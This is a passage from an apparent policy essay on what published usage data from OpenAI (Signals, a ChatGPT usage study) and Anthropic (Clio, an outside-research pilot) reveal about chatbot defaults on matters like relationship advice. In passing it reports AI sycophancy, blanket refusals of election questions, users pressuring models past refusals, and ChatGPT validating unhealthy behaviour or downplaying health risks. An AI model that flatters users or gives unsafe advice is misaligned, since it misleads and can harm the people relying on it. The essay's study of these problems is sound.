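κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

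If two people agreed on 80 percent of messages and would have agreed on 50 percent by chance, kappa would be 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Classifier | Model and the annotators' most common label | One annotator and another |
|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
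| Broad topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| User's satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.20 |

On work, intent and topic, the model agreed with the annotators' most common label more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the most common of three labels is more consistent than any one person's. The classifiers still seem good enough for broad trends. The model chose the topic group that contains relationships less often than the annotators did, so the 1.9 percent may be somewhat low, but 149 messages are too few to estimate by how much.

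Only the satisfaction classifier measures how users received ChatGPT's replies. It checks the user's next message for signs that the reply was good or bad, and otherwise returns "unknown". OpenAI used its larger model GPT-5 for this and didn't disclose the prompt. The classifier's agreement with human annotators was very low, with a kappa of 0.14, and with so few messages the true value could plausibly be between 0.01 and 0.27. The annotators agreed with each other only a little more, so the task itself is probably hard, since people often don't say whether a reply satisfied them.

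Chatterji and colleagues also compared this classifier with about 60,000 cases in which users had rated a reply and then written another message. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as to label it bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely. The classifier therefore seems to miss a lot of dissatisfaction.

By this measure, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Self-expression, the topic group that includes relationships, had the best ratio, at more than seven to one. This may not show that the default on break-ups is good, because a user who hears what she hoped to hear will often sound satisfied. The overall ratio improved over a period that included the flattering GPT-4o update, and the annotators couldn't have corrected for this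 effect because they saw users' messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

### What the study found

In the study, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of use. About one message in ten was a request for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2 percent of messages were about programming. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine first names fell from about 80 percent in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch to 48 percent by June 2025. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46 percent of messages.

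Some of these findings corrected beliefs based on weaker evidence. Marc Zao-Sanders had used posts on Reddit, Quora and other sites to estimate that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships, personal reflection, games and role play together accounted for 2.4 percent of ChatGPT messages. People probably post more readily about an AI companion than about using AI to rewrite an email. A legislator who relied on such posts could have focused mostly on a small part of ChatGPT's use, though a small share of billions of messages is still a large number.

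Like Hicke and Tomlinson, Chatterji and colleagues separated changes in how people used the product from changes in who was using it, by grouping users by sign-up date. Newer groups used ChatGPT less for work, but most of the overall decline in the share of work messages came from declines within every group. On Bing Copilot, most of the change had come from newcomers. A table on break-ups could be divided in the same way.

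OpenAI studied how use varied by occupation through a *data clean room*, a system in which two organisations can run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor supplied publicly available information on the jobs and education of about 130,000 users. A committee of six co-authors and then OpenAI's data partner had to approve each query. The partner allowed results only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, they would have appeared under a broader heading, such as medical professionals, or their results would have been withheld. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

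About 40,000 of these users had usable occupation data. Among people in computer-related jobs, 57 percent of messages concerned work, compared with 40 percent for people outside the professions. Someone setting a model's values would learn little about defaults from these figures, but the same arrangement could be useful for other data. In principle, a developer could link conversations to outside records of what later happened to people and publish only averages. Users might reasonably object to having their relationship questions linked to anything, even under these rules.

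### OpenAI Signals

*How People Use ChatGPT* was a single study, whereas OpenAI means Signals to be permanent, with quarterly updates. OpenAI lists four areas that it measures:

- how adoption and engagement change over time, including by age group;
- how use differs between countries and, where privacy allows, between regions such as US states;
- how much use relates to work, and what kinds of work it involves;
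- what people do with ChatGPT outside work, including learning.

Signals uses the same method and prompts as the earlier study. Each month's figures come from 100,000 messages, according to OpenAI's data dictionary for version 1.0. OpenAI adds random noise to the results to achieve differential privacy. Like the earlier study, Signals leaves out under-18s and people who opted out of training. It also leaves out business accounts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the figures therefore probably understate business use.

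Anyone may download the Signals data. The licence allows people to use, share and adapt it if they credit the source (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*). Critics can therefore run their own calculations and publish the results without asking OpenAI, which makes Signals more useful to them than a report with a few charts.

OpenAI has since published updates. In May, its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages and that Japan had risen from 43rd to 35th in messages per person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also classifies users by the language they write in most. The latest release, described in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026 and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes the Free, Go, Plus and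 Pro plans, but not enterprise accounts or OpenAI's coding product Codex.

The dictionary for version 1.0 defines the 14 columns used across its 16 data files. Two give dates, and two give the results, as a share of messages or a rank. The others cover the user's country, US state (as a code and as a name), age group, subscription plan and the gender that the user's first name suggests, along with the message's topic, intent, relation to work and O*NET activity. No column covers ChatGPT's replies, so the files can't show how often it refused, added a warning, disagreed with the user or gave an opinion. The files also leave out the earlier study's satisfaction classifier, which may be reasonable because it performed poorly.

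For Dana's question, Signals is less informative than the study it grew out of. The files use seven broad topics, and messages about relationships are grouped under "Self-expression" with greetings, small talk, games and role play. A rise in that category could mean that more people were asking about their partners or that more people were saying hello. The files also don't record when users signed up, so a reader can't repeat the comparison between older and newer users that made the earlier study's trends easier to interpret.

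The geographic detail is also uneven. Version 1.0 breaks down the topics of US messages by state, and OpenAI uses some figures for India in its charts. Other countries get only a rank for messages per person, so a reader could learn that Japan had climbed eight places but not what people there were asking about.

This doesn't seem to have changed much in the later releases. OpenAI's page for the October 2026 data describes the same kinds of measures (topics, intent, work, location, age and names) and includes nothing about the model's answers.

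### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic has its own series on AI and work, the Anthropic Economic Index. The first paper in the series, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used Clio's methods to match Claude conversations to occupations. According to Chatterji and colleagues, it assigned 37 percent of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. It also considered whether AI augments people's work or automates it. This distinction partly describes what the model does, but it wouldn't help a legislator decide whether Claude should give Dana an opinion.

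The Index is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages that are about programming with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the fact that Anthropic's paper includes only conversations that might involve an occupational task. Among work-related ChatGPT messages, "technical help", which includes programming, mathematics and data analysis, made up just over 10 percent in July 2025. On that basis the gap is much smaller, though still large. OpenAI also counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations, and a long programming session may contain dozens of messages.

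Advice on contested questions will be even harder to compare than programming, because the companies would also have to agree on what counts as taking a side. To compare two developers' defaults, outsiders would need both developers to use the same definitions and count the same units.

Anthropic has also surveyed 81,000 of its users about their economic concerns and announced a monthly Economic Index Survey. It could use surveys to ask people what they did after they closed the app. Because the subject is economics, the answers so far are more likely to be about jobs than personal relationships.

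### Tasks and conduct

The published reports do best on how often a situation arises, and even there the categories are usually too broad for a particular default.

| What one would need to know | Clio's first results | *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI Signals, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the situation arise? | Partly: shares for large categories, titles for some small ones | Partly: 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection | Barely: seven broad topics |
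| What does the model do in it? | No, though analysts can sort groups by refusals | No | No |
| How do users react? | No | Weakly, through the satisfaction classifier | No |
| What happens to them afterwards? | No | Only whether groups of users keep sending messages | No |
| What would have happened under a different default? | No | No | No |

The Economic Index mainly adds to the top row, for tasks at work.

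Knowing how often a situation arises is still useful. A legislator with limited time should probably spend more of it on a default that affects fifty million messages a day than on one that affects a thousand. Frequency can also change whether a rule is a good one. If a model asked everyone who mentions a break-up whether they feel safe at home, it would slightly annoy most people and greatly help a few. We can't weigh the annoyance against the help without some idea of how many people are in each group.

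In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. A report like Signals, but on Gemini, would not have shown outsiders how many voters this affected, because election questions would fall under "Seeking information", together with shopping and recipes. Clio's approach would have been more useful. When Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections, it found groups such as people who wanted an explanation of the political system. From the size of those groups, legislators could have seen roughly who loses out when a model declines the whole subject. They would also have needed to know how often the model declined, which neither kind of report gave.

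This lack of data on the model's conduct seems to come from choices about what to measure more than from any limit of the method. Both developers' systems can process replies as well as requests. Anthropic can already colour Clio's groups by refusals, and OpenAI's satisfaction classifier already uses the messages that follow a reply. The samples are also large enough to detect a doubling in how often ChatGPT gives opinions on people's partners. If 1.9 percent of the 100,000 messages in a month of Signals data concern relationships and personal reflection, that makes about 1,900 messages, and a share of around 20 percent among them would have a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, before any noise added for privacy.

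There may be good reasons for caution, since a poor measure of conduct could mislead people more than no measure. The kappa of 0.14 for satisfaction shows how badly a classifier can do on a question that sounds simple. Refusals should be much easier to judge than satisfaction, because a refusal is in the text and a user's feelings often aren't. Both companies have also published studies of values and wellbeing that go well beyond tasks, but these were one-off projects, so readers can't follow their measures from quarter to quarter as they can the share of messages about writing.

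Much of what Signals contains serves an economic purpose. Its columns are well suited to a labour ministry that wants to know which tasks people bring to ChatGPT and which regions are falling behind. OpenAI also names civil society and accountability among its concerns, but people who want to hold a company to account usually care more about what its product did than about what its customers typed.

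The open licence doesn't solve this problem, because only OpenAI can produce figures beyond those it has published. Version 1.0 has one table of topics by age group and another of topics by relation to work. A researcher can't combine them to find out what young people ask about outside work, so OpenAI would have to run another query.

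## The case for letting outsiders choose the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably find out how often Claude and ChatGPT advise people to leave their partners, but neither company's regular reports include the figure. The omission may be innocent, since companies naturally study what they find useful. But an accurate report can still leave out whatever would embarrass its publisher or never occurred to the people who designed it. On this view, whoever picks the questions controls what everyone else learns. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that published analyses often answer the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers.

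The remedy is to let an outsider write the question. The developer's system then answers it for each conversation in a large sample and gives the outsider only the totals. For example, a legislator might ask whether Claude advised people like Dana, the teacher whose boyfriend reads her messages, to leave or to stay, or gave them no advice.

If letting outsiders choose the questions worked well, it would weaken the claim that nobody else can match developers' evidence. That claim depends on the legislator being unable to ask follow-up questions after she reads a published table. If she could ask them, she could do some of what a developer's employee does. How much would depend on how quickly the answers came back and whether she could tell when one was wrong.

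### Three routes to the records

Nicholas's 2024 report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, sets out three ways to give outsiders more access.

The first is donation, in which users give researchers their own chat histories. Researchers can then choose their own questions and read the full conversations, but volunteers may differ from other users. Companies can also block donation. Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the political ads they saw, and cited its consent order with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the extension didn't violate the order.

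Companies can also publish transparency reports. In what Nicholas calls the bottom-up approach, a company publishes common patterns it finds in its own data, much as Anthropic did with Clio. In the top-down approach, it asks experts what they need to know and publishes that information. Suppose someone became seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease. Health officials might want to know how many people use the chatbot to diagnose it. Nicholas warns that even a direct answer could mislead them, because some of the people asking about the disease would just be curious or testing the chatbot after seeing the news.

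Finally, companies can share their data directly, by letting researchers analyse it in a secure system or by running queries for them. When Nicholas wrote, no AI company was publicly known to have done this. He pointed out that drug companies share clinical trial data with researchers under US Food and Drug Administration supervision, and that utilities have shared data on electricity use without exposing their customers.

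Nicholas thought transparency reports were better suited to describing what users ask than how a model replies, because replies vary with the wording of the question and the user's settings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reports to study defaults. But variation seems to be a reason to count many replies rather than leave them out. If Claude told 12 percent of people in Dana's position to leave, the figure would be informative even though Claude might answer any one of them differently tomorrow. Separating the default from the effects of users' own instructions would be harder.

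Nicholas also proposed that companies should not have final approval over what researchers publish, or stop them from sharing the underlying data with peer reviewers under suitable safeguards. Neutral third parties should help decide which researchers and projects to accept. He was writing about tools for donated data, but the same conditions make sense when a company runs the queries.

### Who did what in Anthropic's pilot

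On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside groups had designed studies of Claude's users. The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

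Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how the company and the groups divided the work. Each group wrote its own facets, and Anthropic then used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to run them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026.

| Step | The research groups | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | No role in the selection | Picked three groups it already knew and trusted |
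| Writing questions | Chose the topics and wrote the facets | Advised on wording; reviewed legal risk and privacy |
| Paying | Stanford also had a seed grant from its own university | Paid for all the runs, and for tests on public data where necessary |
| Running the analysis | No access to conversations | Did all the computing on its own servers |
| Releasing results | Received what Anthropic approved | Read every group description, removed or altered some, and had the final say |
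| Publishing | Had about 60 days to write a first draft; free to publish unwelcome findings | Could review drafts on four grounds |

The four grounds were users' privacy, information that could help people break Anthropic's rules, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. A company could abuse the accuracy ground by calling an unwelcome conclusion inaccurate. Anthropic says that it asked only for corrections to descriptions of its methods, and that the conclusions belong to the researchers.

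The result is mixed by Nicholas's standards. The agreements gave Anthropic no veto over unflattering findings, and Anthropic published the exact outputs the groups received, so critics can check the researchers' arithmetic. But no neutral party chose the participants, and peer reviewers can't see the underlying conversations because the researchers couldn't either. Anthropic says it chose the groups because they had expertise it lacked and because it trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. That is reasonable for a first attempt but would be a poor permanent method for choosing a company's critics.

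Anthropic changed or withheld a small share of the groups that Clio formed from open-ended answers: 1.9 percent for Stanford, 3.33 percent for Oxford and 1.8 percent for METR. These groups covered 4.28, 3.85 and 2.96 percent of the conversations, respectively. Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had changed and why.

Little was withheld, but the omissions aren't random. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. This is reasonable, since publishing them would help people misuse Claude. But it also leaves gaps in the evidence about what people do after the model refuses, which is one of the subjects that matter for defaults.

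Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the removals differently in Stanford's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They write that Anthropic removed conversations that didn't comply with its usage policies, fewer than 5 percent of the total. Both accounts probably refer to the same removals, but someone who read only the paper would think that misuse in general had been removed, whereas Anthropic says it kept most of it.

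### Stanford's questions about work

Shao and colleagues wanted to know what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep, and where things go wrong. They sampled 249,834 conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts between 25 April and 9 May 2026, leaving out business customers and the coding product Claude Code. They used 17 facets, and Clio sorted the answers into 891 groups.

The researchers had to test their facets without seeing any of these conversations. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5's labels matched 56 percent of theirs at first, and they rewrote the questions until all the labels matched. They measured the final agreement on the same ten conversations they had used to improve the wording, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

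Next, they had Clio apply the facets to 10,000 WildChat conversations and calculated how evenly the answers spread across the categories. Their measure was normalised entropy:

H_norm = H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here K is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i. The result is 0 if every conversation lands in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly. Shao and colleagues report 0.75 for the stakes of the task and 0.80 for how users engaged with Claude's output, so neither facet has nearly all its conversations in one category. The labels could still be wrong, since a classifier that picked categories at random would score close to 1.

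They had Claude rate what was at stake in people's conversations, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm it would do. Among conversations with a task to assess, 20 percent were "ephemeral", 24 percent "operational", 44 percent "consequential" and 12 percent "high-stakes". In legal and financial guidance, about 24 percent were high-stakes.

Anthropic's announcement says that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks, but that share leaves out the 34 percent of conversations in which Shao and colleagues found no task to assess. The 56 percent in the top two categories comes to about 37 percent of the whole sample. The paper's summary similarly says that Claude actively taught in 67 percent of conversations, but that is a share of the 175,000 in which the user seemed to be trying to learn something, and the share of all conversations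 is about 47 percent. Outsiders could catch both slips because the paper reports how many conversations each facet covered.

Users seemed fairly careful. In 72 percent of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and users accepted Claude's output unchanged in 21 percent of the ephemeral conversations and 13 percent of the high-stakes ones. They may also have edited the output after the chat ended, which would not appear in the conversation.

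This study was independent, but its questions were a poor fit for Dana. Its facet on stakes gives examples such as regulatory filings, contracts and software releases. Claude was told to answer "not applicable" for casual chat or questions with no deliverable, and Dana wasn't asking for a deliverable. Her conversation might therefore have counted as having no clear stakes, although few decisions in her life matter more. Personal health and lifestyle guidance scored 1.19 on the study's scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.14 for legal and financial guidance. When outsiders choose the questions, their interests also affect what gets missed, and researchers interested in work will tend to miss different things than a counsellor would.

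### Friction and refusals

For someone setting defaults, the most useful part of the study is about *friction*, which Shao and colleagues define as anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal. The first question was whether a conversation contained any misunderstanding, wrong output, unmet expectation or failed attempt, and 49.7 percent did. For those conversations, Claude described the cause, how the user responded, and whether the friction turned out to be productive.

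| Cause of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| Both sides: an unclear request, which Claude then misread | 42.0% |
| Claude: limits on what it could do | 28.5% |
| Claude: made-up information | 8.3% |
| User: an unclear request | 18.8% |
| User: adversarial intent | 0.6% |

These categories add up to 98.2 percent, and none of them is refusal. The remaining 1.8 percent is friction attributed to Claude. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, includes refusals in the 38.6 percent of friction that Claude caused. That may be right, but the paper's breakdown doesn't confirm it. If refusals made up the whole remainder, they would account for about 2,200 conversations, or just under 1 percent of the sample. There could be many more if Claude classified some refusals as limits on what it could do.

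Refusals do appear in the answers about how users responded. One group of users pressed Claude to get past a refusal by claiming urgency, appealing to emotion or authority, or applying social pressure. The paper doesn't give the group's size, although the released data should include it. A regulator would learn much more from that number if she also knew which subjects the refusals concerned and how often Claude gave in.

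A deeper problem with the categories is that the listed causes on Claude's side are all failures. Stanford's question gave examples such as missing context, made-up information, misreading the user's intent and limited ability. When Dana complains that she didn't ask for a list, Claude may have understood her and been able to answer, but listed considerations because its developer trained it to. Claude could have reported this, since the question was open-ended, but nothing in the wording prompted it to. Someone designing the question to study defaults would ask whether the model misunderstood, was unable to help, or chose not to.

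Shao and colleagues call friction productive when it leads to clarification, better understanding or improved output. By this measure, challenging Claude's reasoning was the most successful response, ending productively 81.5 percent of the time. Correcting a factual error did so 76.8 percent of the time. But if Claude tells Dana to leave because she has demanded an opinion, she might consider the friction productive while someone worried about sycophancy might not. Anthropic's earlier study of personal guidance found that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back.

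The classification can detect this. In one of the paper's WildChat examples, labelled "unproductive", the user challenged a guess about a synthesizer and the assistant backed down without giving any evidence. An empty concession is easier to recognise there than in a conversation about a relationship, because the question of which synthesizer it was has a factual answer.

A similar judgement affects the finding that users responded actively in 78.7 percent of conversations with friction. The Stanford researchers decided by hand which responses counted as active, and they included pressing Claude to get past a refusal. They treat active responses as a good sign. That is probably right for someone debugging a program, but the category also includes someone who invents a medical licence to get a drug dose.

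The percentages for causes and responses are rough because they come from open-ended answers that Clio grouped by similarity. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting and open-ended groups to show what those categories contain. Stanford followed that advice for the stakes of a task and for whether friction was productive, but not for the causes of friction.

### Oxford's questions about feelings

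The Oxford group studied how people seem to feel while using Claude and how Claude is behaving at the time. All its results are preliminary. Anthropic summarised them in August, and in early December 2026 its post still said the group was completing its paper.

According to the summary, certain kinds of behaviour occurred together. People were more positive when Claude was warm, were more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The pairing most relevant to defaults was between Claude refusing or disagreeing and people pushing back. Oxford also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

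The finding about refusals is not surprising, and it's not yet clear how a value-setter could use it. It combines refusal with disagreement, which are different defaults. A model can refuse to discuss a medicine, or it can discuss it freely and tell the user that she's wrong about the dose. A legislator might want less refusal and more disagreement. The summary also gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether pushback was slightly more common after a refusal or almost universal.

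The order of events is also unclear. Claude may have refused first and annoyed the user, or the user may have insisted on something false until Claude disagreed. In Dana's conversation, she pushed back against a list, and Claude then took her side. A facet that covers the whole conversation can show that pushback and disagreement both happened without showing which came first. An outside group could settle the order by asking whether the user objected in the message right after a refusal.

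The classifier may also have created some of the pattern, because the same model labelled both Claude's behaviour and the user's feelings from the same text. If it has already detected a refusal, it may be more likely to label "OK, but why?" as an objection. Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures for Clio come from facets about a conversation's topic. Nobody validated facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions in that work, so Clio's 94 percent accuracy on topics can't support Oxford's results.

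The paper may resolve these doubts when it comes out. Anyone can examine the totals now, since Anthropic released Oxford's data along with Stanford's and METR's.

### The question that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets from that data because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions. It doesn't quote the question, but it explains in its advice to researchers how this can happen.

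If a facet requires an answer about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting and therefore dislikes running. Likewise, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong with all of them. Once Clio has grouped and named these answers, trivial complaints can look like a pattern of misconduct.

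The instructions for naming groups make this worse. Claude is instructed to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff look for abuse. But this can turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user into "uncritical sycophancy". If a legislator saw a group with the second name among conversations about relationships, she might reasonably want to regulate it. She couldn't find out that in most of the group's conversations, Claude had correctly told someone that their partner's behaviour was unkind.

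Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing "not applicable" as an answer, or by first screening for conversations where the question applies. Stanford did both for friction. But neither method will catch every mistake, and the usual way to find the rest is to read some of the conversations. Shao and colleagues say they couldn't check their labels against Claude's real conversations and expect some to be wrong.

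Anthropic's own researchers don't read the conversations in research runs of this kind either, which is presumably why the company only suspected that the Oxford question was faulty. But they can revise their questions and try again, which Anthropic says its staff do many times over several weeks. Outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before Anthropic could share it. Instead, they practised on WildChat and then had one full run on Claude's data.

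WildChat was an imperfect place to test questions. Its users lean towards casual and creative requests, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. For example, a group might test a facet about whether the assistant took a side. In WildChat, the facet might apply mostly to stories with heroes and villains, but in Claude's records it would cover both Dana's conversation and one where somebody asks which of two databases to use. The researchers would discover the confusion only in their final results, if at all.

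The removal also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge Anthropic's decisions. Dropping a faulty measure is good practice, and Anthropic disclosed that it had done so. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a question was dropped because its answers were misleading or because they were embarrassing, since only Anthropic can read the conversations. Publishing the wording of dropped questions would help, because other researchers could run them on WildChat and see whether they fail in the way the company says.

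### METR and the cost of a second question

METR asked how much time people save by using Claude Code, which writes and runs software. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared the estimate with how long the task took with different Claude models. Anthropic sampled usage from weeks before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two periods. The sample included only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

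Early results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones, though people may bring different tasks to a new model. To check Claude's time estimates, METR compared some of them with completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. This is some reassurance, but estimates can rise and fall with the true times and still be twice as long. In early December, Anthropic still described the analysis as unfinished.

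The study has little to do with values, but its design would work well for studying them. A group could measure how often Claude gives an opinion about somebody's partner in the weeks before and after a new model's release. If the rate doubled from one week to the next, the new model would be a more likely cause than a change in the users. None of the three groups asked a question like this. They chose to study work, feelings and productivity, and METR's proposal resembled research that Anthropic was doing itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and examines who makes the decisions in them.

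Anthropic thought the overlap was useful because outsiders could look at similar data and reach their own conclusions. Those conclusions help test whether the company's answers are right. Anthropic also says that its partners pursued research it wouldn't have thought to design. Such research can find things the company wasn't looking for, and defaults probably need more of it.

The pilot was too slow for investigations in which each answer prompts another question. The partnerships began in February 2026, the conversations came from April and May, and the announcement came in late August. Captain Compliance reports that METR had a separate follow-up sample for an addendum, so follow-up analysis may sometimes be possible. But a legislator who wanted to know why users had stopped arguing with Claude might wait half a year for each result, and the company could replace the model in the meantime.

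Some of the delay came from protecting users. Anthropic's staff read every group description by hand, and the company had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify people from the results. Anthropic says the pilot was slow by its own standards and took a lot of staff time, which makes it hard to expand. It is looking for better ways to let outsiders develop their questions in advance. One possibility would be a fixed set of facets, already approved by a privacy team, that outsiders could rerun on new samples without repeating the review. They would have less freedom to invent questions but could follow the same question over time.

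In early December 2026, Anthropic's post still described expansion as undecided. It invited researchers to fill in a form if access would let them do work they couldn't otherwise do. The invitation didn't mention legislators or citizens' panels, so they would probably have to persuade a university group to ask on their behalf, and then Anthropic to accept the group.

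## The case for evidence collected without the developer

Anthropic chose the three groups in its pilot, ran their questions on its own servers and decided which results to release. Research on these terms arguably isn't independent, however well the company behaves. A group that hopes to run a second study has a reason to be tactful in its first, and a group that the company would never invite can't run a study this way at all.

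People who take this view can also argue that outsiders can gather enough evidence themselves. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, compare studying donated chat histories to monitoring drugs after approval, and call their approach "runnable without platform access". Outsiders can also study chats that people have agreed to publish, or send test questions to the models, and none of these methods requires the developer's permission. Whether these methods produce enough evidence depends mostly on who is in the sample.

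### Public collections of chats

The Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat by giving people free use of OpenAI's models through its own web application, in return for permission to collect and publish their conversations. Users needed no account. According to *WildChat* (2024), the institute removed identifying details and released only a scrambled version of each internet address, with a location no more precise than a state. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes the largest public release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and covers models from GPT-3.5 to o1. This release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and has no ratings.

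LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations, many of them from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. *WildVis* (2024) presents a free tool for searching both this collection and WildChat. A legislator could use it to find conversations in which people ask about their partners and read the full replies, which neither Clio's published results nor OpenAI Signals allows.

She would be reading conversations from an unusual group of users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that WildChat's chatbots required no login and didn't have the usual limits on use. They may therefore have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content. Users also had to consent twice, and were told plainly in the second notice that their data might be published.

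Anthropic measured how much this matters when it introduced Clio in 2024, by running the tool on Claude.ai conversations and on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. On Claude.ai, the largest categories included app development, education and business. A large share of WildChat conversations were requests for Midjourney image prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test models' abilities and limits, including a large group that Clio titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". Programming was common in all three datasets and made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in the two public collections.

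These differences distort some kinds of evidence more than others. Thousands of Midjourney prompts make every other subject look rarer, so the share of WildChat conversations about relationships is a poor guide to the share on ChatGPT. People testing a model also react differently from people who need an answer. A tester who gets a refusal has learned what he wanted to know, whereas Dana would be annoyed. The replies are better evidence, because a model receives the same question from Dana whichever website she uses. But WildChat's application may not have given the models the same standing instructions as ChatGPT, and those instructions can change a default.

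Following anyone over time is also hard. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis from their Bing Copilot study, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), on WildChat, where they had to guess from scrambled addresses which conversations came from the same person. They removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or implausibly busy, along with their 677,000 conversations. They also found huge spikes in activity later in the data, much of it not really conversation, and used nothing after August 2024.

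Researchers' own filters can also remove evidence about defaults. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding those that ended in an immediate refusal. The exclusion makes sense because most of these refusals apparently came from invalid input, and the study was about failures in longer exchanges. But a study of what the model declines to discuss would need to include these conversations.

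### A study of donated histories

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website where people do small paid tasks. They paid participants in line with the local minimum wage. Each participant downloaded their complete history with ChatGPT's export feature, and a program on their own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. Participants also gave their age and gender.

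This produced 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022, of which 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, using published criteria. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

They then scored some of the conversations again, this time also giving Gemini a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as illnesses, medicines and family circumstances. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people.

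| Country | Health conversations | High-risk, all conversations | High-risk, conversations with a profile: scored without it | The same conversations: scored with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. High-risk conversations were concentrated in questions about people's own conditions and care, where they made up 40 to 48 percent, compared with 8 to 12 percent for general health information. With the profiles, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked acceptable became high-risk. Fitness advice changed most; heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most adults but dangerous for some people who have had surgery.

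Some of the increase may come from the method. If Gemini receives a list of someone's illnesses and has to judge whether a reply is safe for that person, it will probably look harder for dangers, much as Claude finds faults when a facet is about faults. ChatGPT also couldn't carry information between conversations in the early part of this period, so Gemini sometimes had details about the user that ChatGPT lacked.

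One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations to find out what was wrong with the replies, and found a concrete fault in every one. This is a fairly weak check on Gemini's scores, because a reader who knows that a reply scored badly can usually find something to criticise, but the faults are still informative. In 56 of the 128 conversations, ChatGPT answered a question beyond its competence without referring the user to a professional, or played down how serious the problem was. In a quarter of them, it validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it instead of getting help.

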